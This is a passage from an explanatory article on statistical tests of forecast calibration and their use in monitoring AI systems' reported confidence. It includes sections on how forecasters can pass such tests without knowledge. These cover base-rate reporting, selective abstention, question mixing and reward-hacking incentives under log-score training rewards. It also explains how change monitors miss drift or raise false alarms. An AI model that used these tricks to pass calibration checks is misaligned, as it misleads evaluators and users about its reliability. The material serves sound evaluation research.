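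Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, dropped the requirement that a test end by a fixed date, so their theorem covers sequential tests. It requires only that the decision to reject depend solely on the forecasts and outcomes up to that point. If such a test has a probability of at most ε of rejecting a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can pass with a probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes, and collecting more data does not prevent this. He can therefore have a nearly 95 percent chance of never failing a sequential calibration test at the 5 percent level that uses only the forecasts and outcomes so far.

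These proofs rely on minimax arguments like Hart's. An adversary who picks at random among several possible worlds has in effect picked one more possible world with its own probabilities, and the test has to pass any forecaster who states those probabilities. The forecaster therefore has a passing reply to each of the adversary's strategies, which by the minimax argument implies that a single strategy passes against all of them.

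A tester can avoid the theorem by requiring the forecaster to submit a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every possible history. She can then examine what he would have forecast in histories that did not occur. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be confident of passing. Foster and Vohra warn in their survey that, under a related test, the number of outcomes before an ignorant forecaster fails can be extremely large. An AI system with fixed weights comes closer to being a complete theory than a person does, because an analyst can give it invented histories and record its answers, although she could sample only a few of the possible histories.

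### What the forecaster needs to know

All these strategies assume that the forecaster knows the test. *Predictions as statements and decisions* makes this assumption explicit for defensive forecasting, where the bettor chooses her strategy in advance and tells the forecaster what it is. An AI system answering an outsider's questions would not normally have this information.

Keeping the rule secret helps less than one might expect because, as Foster and Vohra point out in their survey, a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones. Suppose the bettor secretly picks one of ten rules with continuous stakes, and the forecaster knows the list but not her choice. He imagines a second bettor who puts 0.1 on each rule, and he forecasts so that this imagined bettor's total never rises above 1. No single account can then hold more than 1, so no rule can multiply its money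 by more than ten, and the secret rule fails to reach 20. With a hundred equally likely rules, at most five can ever reach 20 if each stops betting when it gets there. His chance of failing is then at most 5 percent, no higher than the limit for an honest forecaster.

A better safeguard is to give the bettor information that the forecaster lacks. In the earlier mix of questions, the true frequency was 50 percent for history and 90 percent for chemistry. A bettor who sees the subject bets nothing when the forecast is 0.5 for a history question or 0.9 for a chemistry question, so a forecaster who can't see the subject has no single number that avoids both bets. A forecaster who can see it can copy the bettor's numbers, but those are the right probabilities, so his ignorance doesn't harm users. The drawback is that the same bettor will reject an honest forecaster who can't see the subject.

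The theorems also put no limit on how much the forecaster can compute. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, constructed a test that runs in time proportional to the length of the record, but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving very hard problems. The survey describes a version in which the test treats the outcomes as a number followed by its factors, and fails anyone who did not give a high probability to the correct factors when they appeared. A forecaster who knows how the data arise can pass easily, while one who doesn't has to factor large numbers, which probably no efficient algorithm can do. In the 2006 version of Fortnow and Vohra's paper, the ignorant forecaster has to solve PSPACE-hard problems, which are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

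These tests are meant to prove a point, and ordinary calibration tests do not offer the same protection against forecasters who pass without knowledge. Vovk and colleagues found each forecast by halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times.

Comparison with another forecaster can also expose a forecaster who lacks knowledge. According to the survey, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed number of outcomes. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) proposed a test of whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others predict, and showed that an ignorant forecaster cannot guarantee a pass. The first result holds only if one of the forecasters knows the true probabilities. Olszewski and Sandroni found that when none of them does, they can pass tests designed to pick out an informed forecaster,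 even without coordinating.

Most forecasters don't try to game a test, and they can easily fail one. The survey quotes Philip Tetlock's figures for pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65 percent probability to favourable scenarios that came true 15 percent of the time, while pessimists gave 70 percent to bleak ones that came true 12 percent of the time.

### Calibeating

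A forecaster who focuses on passing the test may discard what he knows about the events. Foster and Hart found a simple rule that makes him calibrated without losing that knowledge. The rule replaces each probability he states with the frequency of true outcomes on the earlier occasions when he stated it. If it rained on 40 percent of the past days for which he said 70 percent, his next forecast of 70 percent becomes 40 percent. The rule changes his probabilities but not how he grouped the days, so it preserves whatever he knew about which days were alike.

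They call this calibeating, because the corrected forecasts beat the original Brier score by the original calibration loss, up to an error that vanishes as the record grows. For yes/no outcomes,

corrected Brier score ≤ original refinement loss + m(log t + 1)/t,

where m is the number of different probabilities the forecaster uses and t is the number of outcomes. The bound holds for every sequence, even one that an adversary chooses.

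System B from the first section used two probabilities and had a calibration loss of 0.01. The error term drops below that loss after about 1,700 outcomes, and from then on the bound guarantees an improvement. A system that uses 50 probabilities would need about 60,000 outcomes for the same guarantee. These figures are for the worst case, which is far from typical. If the outcomes are independent and the correction starts from B's own probabilities, the correction breaks even on average after about 80 claims at each of the two probabilities.

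Dawid called this kind of correction incoherent. The bettor makes the same correction when she learns q from the record, so a forecaster who makes it first leaves her much less to win. The corrected forecasts can still be miscalibrated, but Foster and Hart give a second, randomised procedure that keeps the gain and is also calibrated.

Since anyone can achieve calibration, Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score instead. This works for ranking forecasters but not for passing or failing a single forecaster, because the best attainable score depends on how predictable the events are, which the tester doesn't know. Foster and Vohra make this argument about the logarithmic score in their survey.

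### Plainer routes to a pass

A system can pass a weak test by stating the base rate, without knowing the bettor's rule. Dawid mentions a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain. The forecaster doesn't even need to know that frequency at the start. After r rainy days out of n, he can state (r + 1)/(n + 2), and he will be calibrated in the long run if the frequency converges, whether or not the days are independent. An AI system that gets 70 percent of its answers right and always reports 0.7 passes in the same way. Dawid suggests looking only at days that follow a rainy day, which reveals that the base-rate forecaster is miscalibrated on those days if the weather tends to persist.

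The choice of questions also affects whether a system passes. Suppose a system reports 0.9 on hard questions and gets 80 percent of them right. Adding an equal number of easier questions, on which its 0.9 is correct, raises the overall frequency to 85 percent, and a bettor who knows that frequency then needs about 245 outcomes instead of 67 to detect the miscalibration. If the system instead gets every added question right while still reporting 0.9, the overall frequency is exactly 90 percent, and a test that uses only the stated probabilities has no overall miscalibration to detect.

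Forecasts that take the form of a range allow a cruder trick. Someone who has to give 90 percent intervals for tomorrow's temperature could name −100 to 100 degrees on nine days out of ten and an impossible range on the tenth. The intervals would contain the actual temperature 90 percent of the time, exactly as required, but would be useless for predicting it.

When a system abstains from some questions, a pass is evidence only about the kinds it answered. In Dawid's theorem, the choice of days can depend on anything known beforehand, so an honest forecaster can skip questions and still expect to be calibrated on the rest. But a system that answers questions on chemistry and declines those on history may pass without providing any evidence about history. To address this, an analyst can choose the questions herself, ask for a probability on every one and publish the share left unanswered.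 She must not let anyone drop questions after seeing the outcomes, because that person could produce any frequency they wanted.

### Training on calibration rewards

Developers can also make calibration part of a model's training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a guess costs nothing. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that such training often makes calibration worse. In their alternative, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model states a confidence p along with its answer, and the reward is the outcome minus the Brier score:

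Y − (p − Y)².

If the answer is right with probability r, the expected reward is highest at p = r, where it equals r². A model that is right 60 percent of the time earns 0.36 on average by reporting 0.6 and only 0.20 by reporting 1. Because r² increases with r, a model never gains by giving a worse answer. This would not hold with the logarithmic score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model could then escape the penalty by giving wrong answers with a confidence near 0. Such an answer earns about 0, while an honest attempt with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The expected reward for an honest attempt is above 0 only when r is above about 65 percent.

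*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score in the reward and uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer. It aims to improve calibration without substantially reducing accuracy.

A reward of this kind tests the model thousands of times, and the model can do fairly well by learning the base rate. If nothing in its processing separates its right answers from its wrong ones, its best policy is to give its average accuracy as its confidence on every training question. It would then be calibrated on questions like those and possibly nowhere else. If it reported 0.7 on a new task where it was right half the time, a bettor who knew its true accuracy would need only about 34 outcomes to reject the claim that it was calibrated. Results outside the training tasks are therefore more informative.

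Damani and colleagues report that RLCR substantially improved calibration on datasets both inside and outside the training domain, while accuracy stayed strong. It outperformed both ordinary reinforcement learning and separate classifiers trained to assign confidence afterwards. The improvement outside the training domain is evidence against the worst case, in which the model has learned only a base rate for its training questions. It doesn't show that the model would pass a test of exact calibration, because a model can be better calibrated than its competitors and still be miscalibrated.

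## Detecting calibration that changes over time

A system that was well calibrated in January may be overconfident by June because its developer has replaced the model or its users have started asking different questions. The betting test remains valid through such a change but can be slow to detect it. The bettor loses money while the system is calibrated, and she has to win it back before her wealth can approach 20.

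Suppose the system reports 90 percent confidence, the bettor always uses q = 0.8, and the first 200 answers contain 20 errors, the number expected from a calibrated system. Her capital falls from 1 to 0.889^180 × 2^20, or about 0.00065. If the system is right only 80 percent of the time after that, she needs about 165 more answers to get back to 1 and another 67 to reach 20, or about 233 in total. Every ten answers that the system gave while it was calibrated add about eight to the wait, so after 5,000 calibrated answers she would need about 4,200 answers at 80 percent accuracy to reach 20.

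A bettor who learns q from the record avoids most of the losses but is slow to detect the change. If she starts from ten invented answers, nine of them right, she still has about 0.20 after the 200 good answers, because her q has stayed close to 0.9. But those answers dominate her estimate, so it moves slowly towards 0.8. She needs about 210 answers after the change to detect it, compared with about 110 if the system had been overconfident from the start.

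### Betting on every possible start time

The bettor would do best to start betting at the moment of the change. Since she doesn't know when that is, she can divide her money among all possible start times. She sets aside 1/2 for an account that starts with the first outcome, 1/6 for one that starts with the second, 1/12 for the third, and in general 1/(t(t + 1)) for the t-th. These amounts add up to 1. She leaves each account untouched until its start time and then uses it to bet on every outcome.

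She doesn't need to keep the accounts separately if they all make the same bet on each outcome. Write eₜ for the factor from the t-th bet and Mₜ for the total in the active accounts, with M₀ = 0. Then

Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1/(t(t + 1))).

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) gives this update and a short proof that it is valid. After t outcomes, the idle accounts still hold 1/(t + 1). The total of idle and active money starts at 1 and is a martingale if every bet is fair, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent. The same bound holds for the active money because it is always slightly less than the total.

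The drawback is that late accounts start with very little money. The account that opens at outcome 500 has to multiply its money by 500 × 501 × 20, or about 5 million. If the system's accuracy falls to 80 percent at that point, this account needs about 347 outcomes, while a bettor who put all her money on a change at the start would need 67. Accounts that opened shortly before or after it also grow, and together they reach 20 after roughly 250 outcomes. The wait grows only with the logarithm of the time of the change. For a change at outcome 5,000, the corresponding account needs about 450 outcomes, compared with 4,200 for the single running product.

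An analyst who knows when changes are likely can detect them sooner by opening accounts only at those times, such as when a developer releases a new version. The sixth such account starts with 1/42 and has to multiply its money by 840, which takes about 152 outcomes.

### Accepting occasional false alarms

Some teams can live with a false alarm every year or two if they learn of real changes sooner. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure gives them this trade. It puts a full unit of new money into the bets before every outcome:

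Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1).

If the system is calibrated, the expected total after t outcomes is t, the amount of money the bettor has put in. Likewise, the expected total at the moment of a false alarm equals the expected number of outcomes so far. The total at that moment is at least the threshold, so the average number of outcomes until a false alarm, called the average run length, is also at least the threshold. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is no longer bounded by 5 percent, and a long enough record will almost certainly contain one.

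A threshold of 20 would be useless because it guarantees an average of only 20 outcomes before a false alarm. With a threshold of 1,000, the procedure detects the fall from 90 to 80 percent after roughly 60 outcomes on average, whether the system had been calibrated for 200 outcomes or 5,000. A service that graded 1,000 answers a day and wanted no more than one false alarm a year would need a threshold of 365,000, which adds about 130 outcomes to the average detection delay.

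The classical procedure multiplies likelihood ratios, so it requires exact probability models for the data before and after the change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, show that any valid e-values can be used instead. They apply this to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeds 80. The null hypothesis was an average margin of −1 or worse, and the threshold was 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. They also note that if the accounts' starting amounts add up to at most 1, the same procedure bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. The start-time mixture is one such procedure, so choosing between the two methods means choosing how much money each new account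 receives.

The related cumulative sum (CUSUM) method tracks only the account with the most money. In its simplest form, the bettor tops her capital up to 1 whenever it falls below 1. At the same threshold, CUSUM never raises an alarm sooner than the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, so Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev-Roberts when no lower threshold can be calculated for CUSUM.

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, calculate their chart's limit by simulation. At each step, they simulate thousands of sets of outcomes from the stated probabilities and set the limit so that a calibrated system always has the same small chance of a false alarm. The analyst has to specify in advance what kind of miscalibration she expects, using two numbers. One multiplies the odds and the other stretches or shrinks the log odds. For example, if she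 expects the true odds to be half the stated ones, the chart uses 82 percent as the alternative when the system states 90 percent.

In simulations with one outcome per step and a false alarm chance of 0.5 percent per step, the chart averaged 225 to 234 steps before a false alarm. When the true odds were half or double the stated odds, it signalled after about 37 or 38 steps. When the true log odds were half or double the stated log odds, it took 28 and 43 steps respectively. These conditions were favourable because the chart was set to detect the same error that Franck and colleagues had built in, and the predictions were wrong from the first step. The chart will take longer to signal if the analyst guesses the wrong size of error, and it may never signal if the analyst guesses the wrong direction.

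### Monitoring for change alone

All these methods test the null hypothesis that the system is calibrated. A team that already knows its model is somewhat overconfident, and has allowed for that, may only want an alert if the error changes, so its null hypothesis is that the error is stable. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) provides a general framework for detecting changes when the distribution is unknown both before and after the change.

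Farran's PITMonitor tests whether the calibration of numerical forecasts is stable. It computes Z, the probability integral transform, for each outcome and ranks it among all the values so far. If the Z values are independent and share one distribution, whatever that is, each new value is equally likely to take any rank. The monitor bets on the ranks that have come up most often and combines the bets with the start-time mixture. Apart from false alarms, it raises no alarm for a model that is always miscalibrated in the same way, but it may raise one when a model's calibration improves.

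Farran tested it with a neural network that predicted an artificial quantity. Each of 10,000 streams had 2,500 outcomes before the change and 2,500 after.

| Type of change | Runs detected | Average delay | Average delay of ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, affecting all inputs | 96.2% | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 96.2% | 189 | 27 |
| Local, spreading in three steps | 96.2% | 1,919 | 115 |

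PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8 percent of the streams and detected the change in all the others. ADWIN, an older method that compares recent data with earlier data, did better on every measure here, with 0.9 percent false alarms and 99.1 percent detection. But ADWIN's false alarm rate is not guaranteed over an unlimited period, and four of the other six standard detectors raised false alarms in more than 90 percent of streams at their default settings. PITMonitor has trouble detecting a change that follows a long stable period. By then its betting pattern reflects thousands of old ranks, and the new Z values gradually join the reference set, so the signal can fade before the capital reaches 20.

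Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates two kinds of change in models that predict whether borrowers will repay a mortgage early. A fall in interest rates can raise the number of early repayments without affecting which borrowers are most likely to make them. In that case the model needs only a new overall level. If the scores no longer separate borrowers as they used to, it needs a proper review. Xu writes the log odds of early repayment as

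α + β × (log odds stated by the model),

where α is the level and β the slope. Once the number of repayments in a month is given, the probability that they came from one particular set of loans depends only on β. A monitor that bets on which loans were repaid, given how many, therefore ignores changes in level.

To detect a changed slope, Xu starts a new confidence sequence every month and raises an alarm when no single value of β lies in all of them. This guarantees only an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm, but in simulations with a constant slope on the same 116 monthly loan books, at most about 4 percent of runs had one. On US loans from 2016 to 2025, the method detected a fall in slope in April 2018 for a model not updated since 2015. A separate product that tests for an unacceptably low slope never reached 20. The two results are consistent because the slope had changed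 but its average over the period was still well above the limit. For a model retrained every January, the method detected a rise in August 2019. In an earlier period, the retrained model's alarm came in January 2005, the month of its first retraining after monitoring began, so the update itself may have caused the alarm.

A valid monitor can also miss most of the miscalibration it is meant to detect. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) simulated a robot that estimated its position while a steady push, which its software ignored, moved it off course. At each step the monitor chose a random direction, checked whether the true position lay within the software's 90 percent interval along that direction, and bet that this would happen less than 90 percent of the time. With the baseline push, the monitor's capital crossed 20 in 3 of 20 runs of 500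 steps. With twice the push, it crossed 20 in 9 of 20 runs, typically after about 143 steps.

With half the push, no run crossed the threshold. Valentin takes this as a sign of good false alarm control, but the software did not account for the push in those runs either, so they may be missed detections. The error lay mainly along the direction of the push, and a monitor that picks directions at random places many of its bets on other directions.

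### When a monitor never stops raising alarms

A stability monitor's guarantee depends on its null hypothesis describing the data when nothing is wrong. Han and Qu (2026) tested this in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, using three AI forecasting models on five real data streams, including electricity use, traffic and weather. A small program corrected each model's forecasts as outcomes arrived. The monitor bet against the hypothesis that the forecast errors were exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If that were true, about 7 of the 135 runs should have produced a false alarm at the 5 percent level. All 135 raised alarms, ranging from 18 to 1,340 per run.

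The monitor worked as designed on exchangeable artificial data, where at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm. Two features of the real set-up could have caused false alarms. Each forecast covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next, so consecutive errors were bound to be similar. The correcting program also kept changing in response to the outcomes, which changed the errors fed to the monitor. When Han and Qu ran the full set-up on artificial data without drift, it raised alarms in all 60 runs. Switching to e-detectors did not help, since they raised alarms in all 135 real runs even at a threshold of 100,000.

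The alarms did damage because each one automatically made the correcting program more sensitive to new data, and repeated alarms kept it that way. When an unusual episode occurred in the weather data, one model's error reached about twelve times what it would have been without the monitor. With the other two models, the program broke down completely in all six runs. A simple rule that limited the influence of extreme errors provided most of the benefit, though it had no statistical guarantee.

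A direct test of calibration relies on a weaker assumption, since null hypothesis (c) allows outcomes to depend on each other. Exchangeability and PITMonitor's assumption of independent Z values both rule out most such dependence. But overlapping forecasts also violate the betting test's requirement that one outcome be known before the next bet. Before relying on any monitor, an analyst can replace the real outcomes with artificial ones drawn from the stated probabilities and count the alarms. This will catch errors in the program, but it would not have exposed Han and Qu's problem, which came from the real data and the feedback. Analysts should therefore investigate an alarm before letting it change the system automatically.

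A monitor can raise an unnecessary alarm by detecting a real change that doesn't make the predictions worse. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give the example of a program that predicts hospital patients' risk of sepsis. An influx of young adults, whom the training data cover well, changes the inputs without harming the predictions, but a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children makes the predictions worse. Their monitor reweights past cases to match the new mix of patients, and raises an alarm only if the predictions still look wrong or the new patients are too different from any past ones.

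### Who owns a track record

An AI system's stated probabilities depend on the model, but also on the instructions in its prompt, its search tools, its text-generation settings and any formula that corrects its raw confidence. If one of these other factors changes, whether the record can continue depends on what the analyst is testing.

If an evaluator is testing the claim that every probability a service publishes is calibrated, she can carry the bettor's capital across model updates. Under that claim, each bet is fair no matter which version stated the probability, so the test's limit on false alarms still holds. But a rejection is then evidence only that the service was miscalibrated at some point in its history, and the version responsible may have been retired.

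If the claim is about the current version, the bettor's capital has to start again at 1. If she had 15 when the developer replaced the old version and carried it over, a perfectly calibrated successor could have up to a 75 percent chance of failing the test, because her capital would only have to grow by a third to reach 20. If the old version was calibrated and had reduced her capital to 0.00065, carrying that over would delay the detection of a bad successor by months. A developer who advertises a new model with its predecessor's record makes the same mistake.

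The bettor can always use the old version's record as a pilot set when she chooses q for the new one. An update that leaves every answer and probability unchanged, such as a new screen layout, doesn't require a restart. The analyst can check for changes by putting a fixed set of old questions to both versions, without waiting for outcomes. If an update arrives while forecasts are still open, each outcome counts towards the version that stated the probability.

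Restarting the test at every update makes false rejections more likely. If each of 20 calibrated versions gets a new test at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false rejection can be as high as 64 percent. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which studies language models that look up documents before answering, simulated 100 updates with a new test at the 5 percent level each time. An alarm or a failed certificate occurred in 99 percent of runs. With a single capital that was never reset, the rate was 4.9 percent, within the allowed 10 percent. An analyst who wants to test each version separately can give the k-th version a starting capital of 1/(k(k + 1)), so that the chance of ever rejecting a calibrated version is at most 5 percent.

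Users can change what they ask while the system stays the same. The system from earlier sections that reports 0.7 on every history and chemistry question looks calibrated only while the two subjects are equally common. If users begin to ask mostly about history, its overall accuracy drops and the bettor starts to win. Restarting the record would throw away valid evidence, because accuracy within each subject has not changed. A better approach is to record the subject of every question and keep a separate account for each subject. Earlier evidence may not apply to entirely new kinds of input. Franck and colleagues describe a program for telling vehicles from animals that loses its calibration when the images include birds and aeroplanes, which it never saw in training.

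### Months in service

Outcomes must arrive quickly enough for anyone to test a version before its developer replaces it. The table compares an event forecaster with 40 resolved questions a month and a question-answering system with 1,000 graded answers a month. The stated probability is 90 percent in every case.

| Miscalibration and method | Outcomes needed | At 40 a month | At 1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
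| Right 80% of the time from launch, q = 0.8 | 67 | 1.7 months | 2 days |
| Right 80% of the time from launch, q learned | 140 | 3.5 months | 4 days |
| Right 85% of the time from launch, q learned | 560 | 14 months | 17 days |
| Falls to 80% after 120 good outcomes, single product with q = 0.8 | 167 | 4.2 months | 5 days |
| Falls to 80% after 120 good outcomes, Shiryaev-Roberts with threshold 1,000 | about 60 | 1.5 months | 2 days |

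If each version stays in service for six months, the forecaster produces 240 outcomes per version. That is enough to detect a ten-point error present from launch, but usually not a five-point one. If a version's accuracy falls halfway through its service, the single running product will typically still be below 20 when the version is retired. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure would usually detect the fall before then, but it would also raise a false alarm about every 25 months on average. The same threshold would allow a false alarm about once a month for the question-answering system, so that system needs a higher threshold, and it produces enough outcomes to use one.

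## Testing the confidence an AI system reports in its own answers

Self-reported confidence is easier to test than event forecasts because a grader can mark the answer to a factual question within seconds, while the outcome of an event may not be known for months. The analyst first has to decide which confidence number to test, because one system can supply several for the same answer.

### Where the number comes from

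The simplest way to get an AI system's confidence is to ask it to answer a question and then state its confidence as a percentage, a score or a phrase. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model writes its reasoning, then its answer, and then a confidence score between 0 and 1 that depends on both.

A second method uses the probabilities from which a language model generates its text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). On a multiple-choice question, the analyst can take the probability of the letter the model chose. Free-form answers are harder because there are many ways to word the same answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a question about which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. A score based on token probabilities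 was 0.82 for "concave", 0.59 for "concave lens", which is the same answer, and 0.59 for the wrong answer, "convex". The three scores add up to 2, so they can't be the probabilities of three separate outputs.

The third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 samples give the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 0.7. This measures how reproducible an answer is, so a system that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a confidence of 1. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses e-values to decide when a system has sampled enough to identify its most probable answer. The method limits the chance of certifying an answer that is not the most probable one. Concluding that the certified answer is correct requires the further assumption that the majority is usually right, which the paper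 checks by experiment.

The analyst should test each method of obtaining a system's confidence as a separate forecaster, because the system's token probabilities may be calibrated while its stated percentages are not. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar (2026) that a model's internal state represents calibration and stated confidence along orthogonal directions, so one can vary without the other.

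A model can also report different confidence depending on how it is asked. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked three models for their confidence in their answers to causal judgement questions, both as fair betting odds and as a score from 0 to 100. When a short prompt asked only for the odds, GPT-4o gave 1:1 (50 percent confidence) 81 percent of the time. For the other two models, the odds had no significant association with either accuracy or the scores.

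*CALIBER* (2026) stresses that it also matters when a system is asked for its confidence, because the system has more information after it has worked on a problem. Suppose a system that gets 70 percent of its answers right reports 0.7 on every question before reasoning. After reasoning, it reports 0.9 on 60 percent of the questions and 0.4 on the rest, and its accuracy in each group matches the number it reported. Both sets of numbers are calibrated, but a bettor who used the later numbers to bet against the earlier ones would typically reject the earlier ones after about 20 questions. A fair test uses only information available when the system stated its confidence.

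### What studies have found

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large language models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues studied chat models, which are trained further on human feedback, and found that the percentages these models wrote in their answers were usually better calibrated than their token probabilities. Miao Xiong and colleagues, in a paper first released that year, found that such written percentages were still too high and mostly between 80 and 100.

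Later studies usually report the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. A positive error is not enough to reject calibration, because a perfectly calibrated system that gave 300 answers, spread evenly over ten bins, would have an average error of about 0.06 by chance.

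Token probabilities can be quite accurate after a correction. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) corrected the token probabilities of several models and tested the result on separate questions. The average error was below 5 percent on most benchmarks and highest, at 7.4 percent, on a set of medical exam questions. GPT-4o's error never exceeded 4.8 percent. A bettor who knows the true frequency needs nearly 400 answers to detect a consistent five-point gap at 80 percent confidence, so a system with errors this small could pass a short test.

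Stated percentages have a more mixed record. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) asked models to rate their confidence in their answers to short factual questions from 0 to 100. The models were clearly worse calibrated on knowledge specific to one language than on general knowledge. All five reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, ranked among the six best calibrated.

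On logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found some models whose stated confidence was usually wrong by 70 to 90 percentage points. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 did much better overall, but their worst confidence bins were still off by 50 and 75 points. The worst bin is a fragile measure, because a bin containing a single wrong answer given at 75 percent confidence has a gap of 75 points. The paper also calculates a user's losses from overconfidence. If a model claims 95 percent confidence but is right 70 percent of the time, someone who repeatedly risks $19 to win $1 on its answers loses $5 per bet on average. A bettor on the other side who knew the true accuracy would need only about nine answers to reject the claim that the model is calibrated.

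The best-known figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Scale AI computes a calibration error from the confidence each model states in its answers. It squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them, and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the company's results as of February 18, 2026.

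| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |

A model's average confidence is at most the figure in the last column, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed this kind of calibration error. That figure varies far less across models than accuracy does. This would fit models that state high confidence in nearly everything and differ in calibration error mainly because some get more questions right. A falling calibration error on this exam is therefore weak evidence that models are getting better at recognising their own mistakes. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported significantly lower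 errors for those two models than for their predecessors.

The figures in the table are eight months old, and they measure calibration on an unusual set of questions. The exam's organisers tried candidate questions on leading models of the time and rejected those that the models could answer. This selection makes even a calibrated system look overconfident. If a system states 90 percent confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, its accuracy on an exam made up of the other 100 would be zero. The effect should be smaller for models that weren't used in the selection. The results still matter for policy debates because miscalibration on this exam is one of the six tests in the Center for AI Safety's risk index, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*.

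An analyst hardly needs a sophisticated test for gaps this large. If a model states 95 percent confidence and is right 46 percent of the time, a bettor who doesn't know the true frequency in advance and has to learn it needs about five answers to detect the gap. Sequential tests are more useful for gaps of five or ten points, where chance could explain a short record.

### A protocol for a question set

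The analyst should settle the following before the system answers its first question.

1. Write down the exact prompt, the system version and its settings, and how to extract the confidence from the output.
2. Choose the grader and the marking rules, including what to do with refusals and partly correct answers.
3. Fix the null hypothesis, any margin, the threshold for capital and the rule that turns each stated p into a rival q.
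4. Put the questions in a random order once, and publish the seed of the random number generator.
5. Save every answer and its confidence before any grading begins, and hide the confidence from the grader.

The prompt belongs on this list because its wording can change the confidence the system reports. *Calibration Is Not Enough* compared variations such as asking for a number between 0.0 and 1.0 and asking for one on a scale from 0 to 10. Larger models gave more stable figures across prompts. An analyst who tries several prompts and tests only the one that looks worst calibrated has chosen what to test after seeing the outcomes.

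Benchmark questions have no natural order, so an analyst who is free to rearrange them can wrongly reject a perfectly calibrated system by putting a few of its errors first.

Henzi and colleagues showed that averaging the capital over several orders is valid. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) instead registers 22 orders in advance and uses the smallest of the 22 final capitals. The smallest can't exceed the capital from any single order, so the false alarm rate stays within its limit, but the test loses some power.

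The analyst doesn't have to choose all the questions in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests in which an auditor chooses each new case based on earlier results. An analyst testing calibration can therefore concentrate on subjects where the system has looked overconfident. She is then testing claim (d), that each probability is right given everything known about the question. Rejecting that claim gives little information about the system's accuracy on a typical mix of questions.

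Repeated samples of one question should count as one unit. Suppose the analyst samples every question five times, and the system either knows the answer or gets it wrong every time. With a stated confidence of 0.9 and q = 0.8, a question the system doesn't know multiplies her capital by 2⁵, or 32, which is enough to raise an alarm. A calibrated system has a 10 percent chance of failing the first question, twice the permitted false alarm rate of 5 percent. She can instead average the five factors and multiply her capital by the average, which is 2 if all five answers are wrong. If the system is calibrated, each factor has an expected value of 1, and so does their average, however closely the samples are related. The same applies to several questions about one passage. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) takes a similar approach to the general problem,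 updating its evidence one cluster at a time.

### A simulated run

Suppose a system reports confidence levels of 100, 95, 90, 80 and 60 percent in turn, while its true accuracy at those levels is 90, 80, 75, 65 and 50 percent. The bettor assumes the true odds are half the stated ones, so for a stated confidence p her rival probability is q = p/(2 − p). A right answer then multiplies her capital by 1/(2 − p) and a wrong one by 2/(2 − p). At 60 percent, these factors are 0.71 and 1.43. She treats 100 percent as 97.5 percent, under a rounding rule she fixed beforehand.

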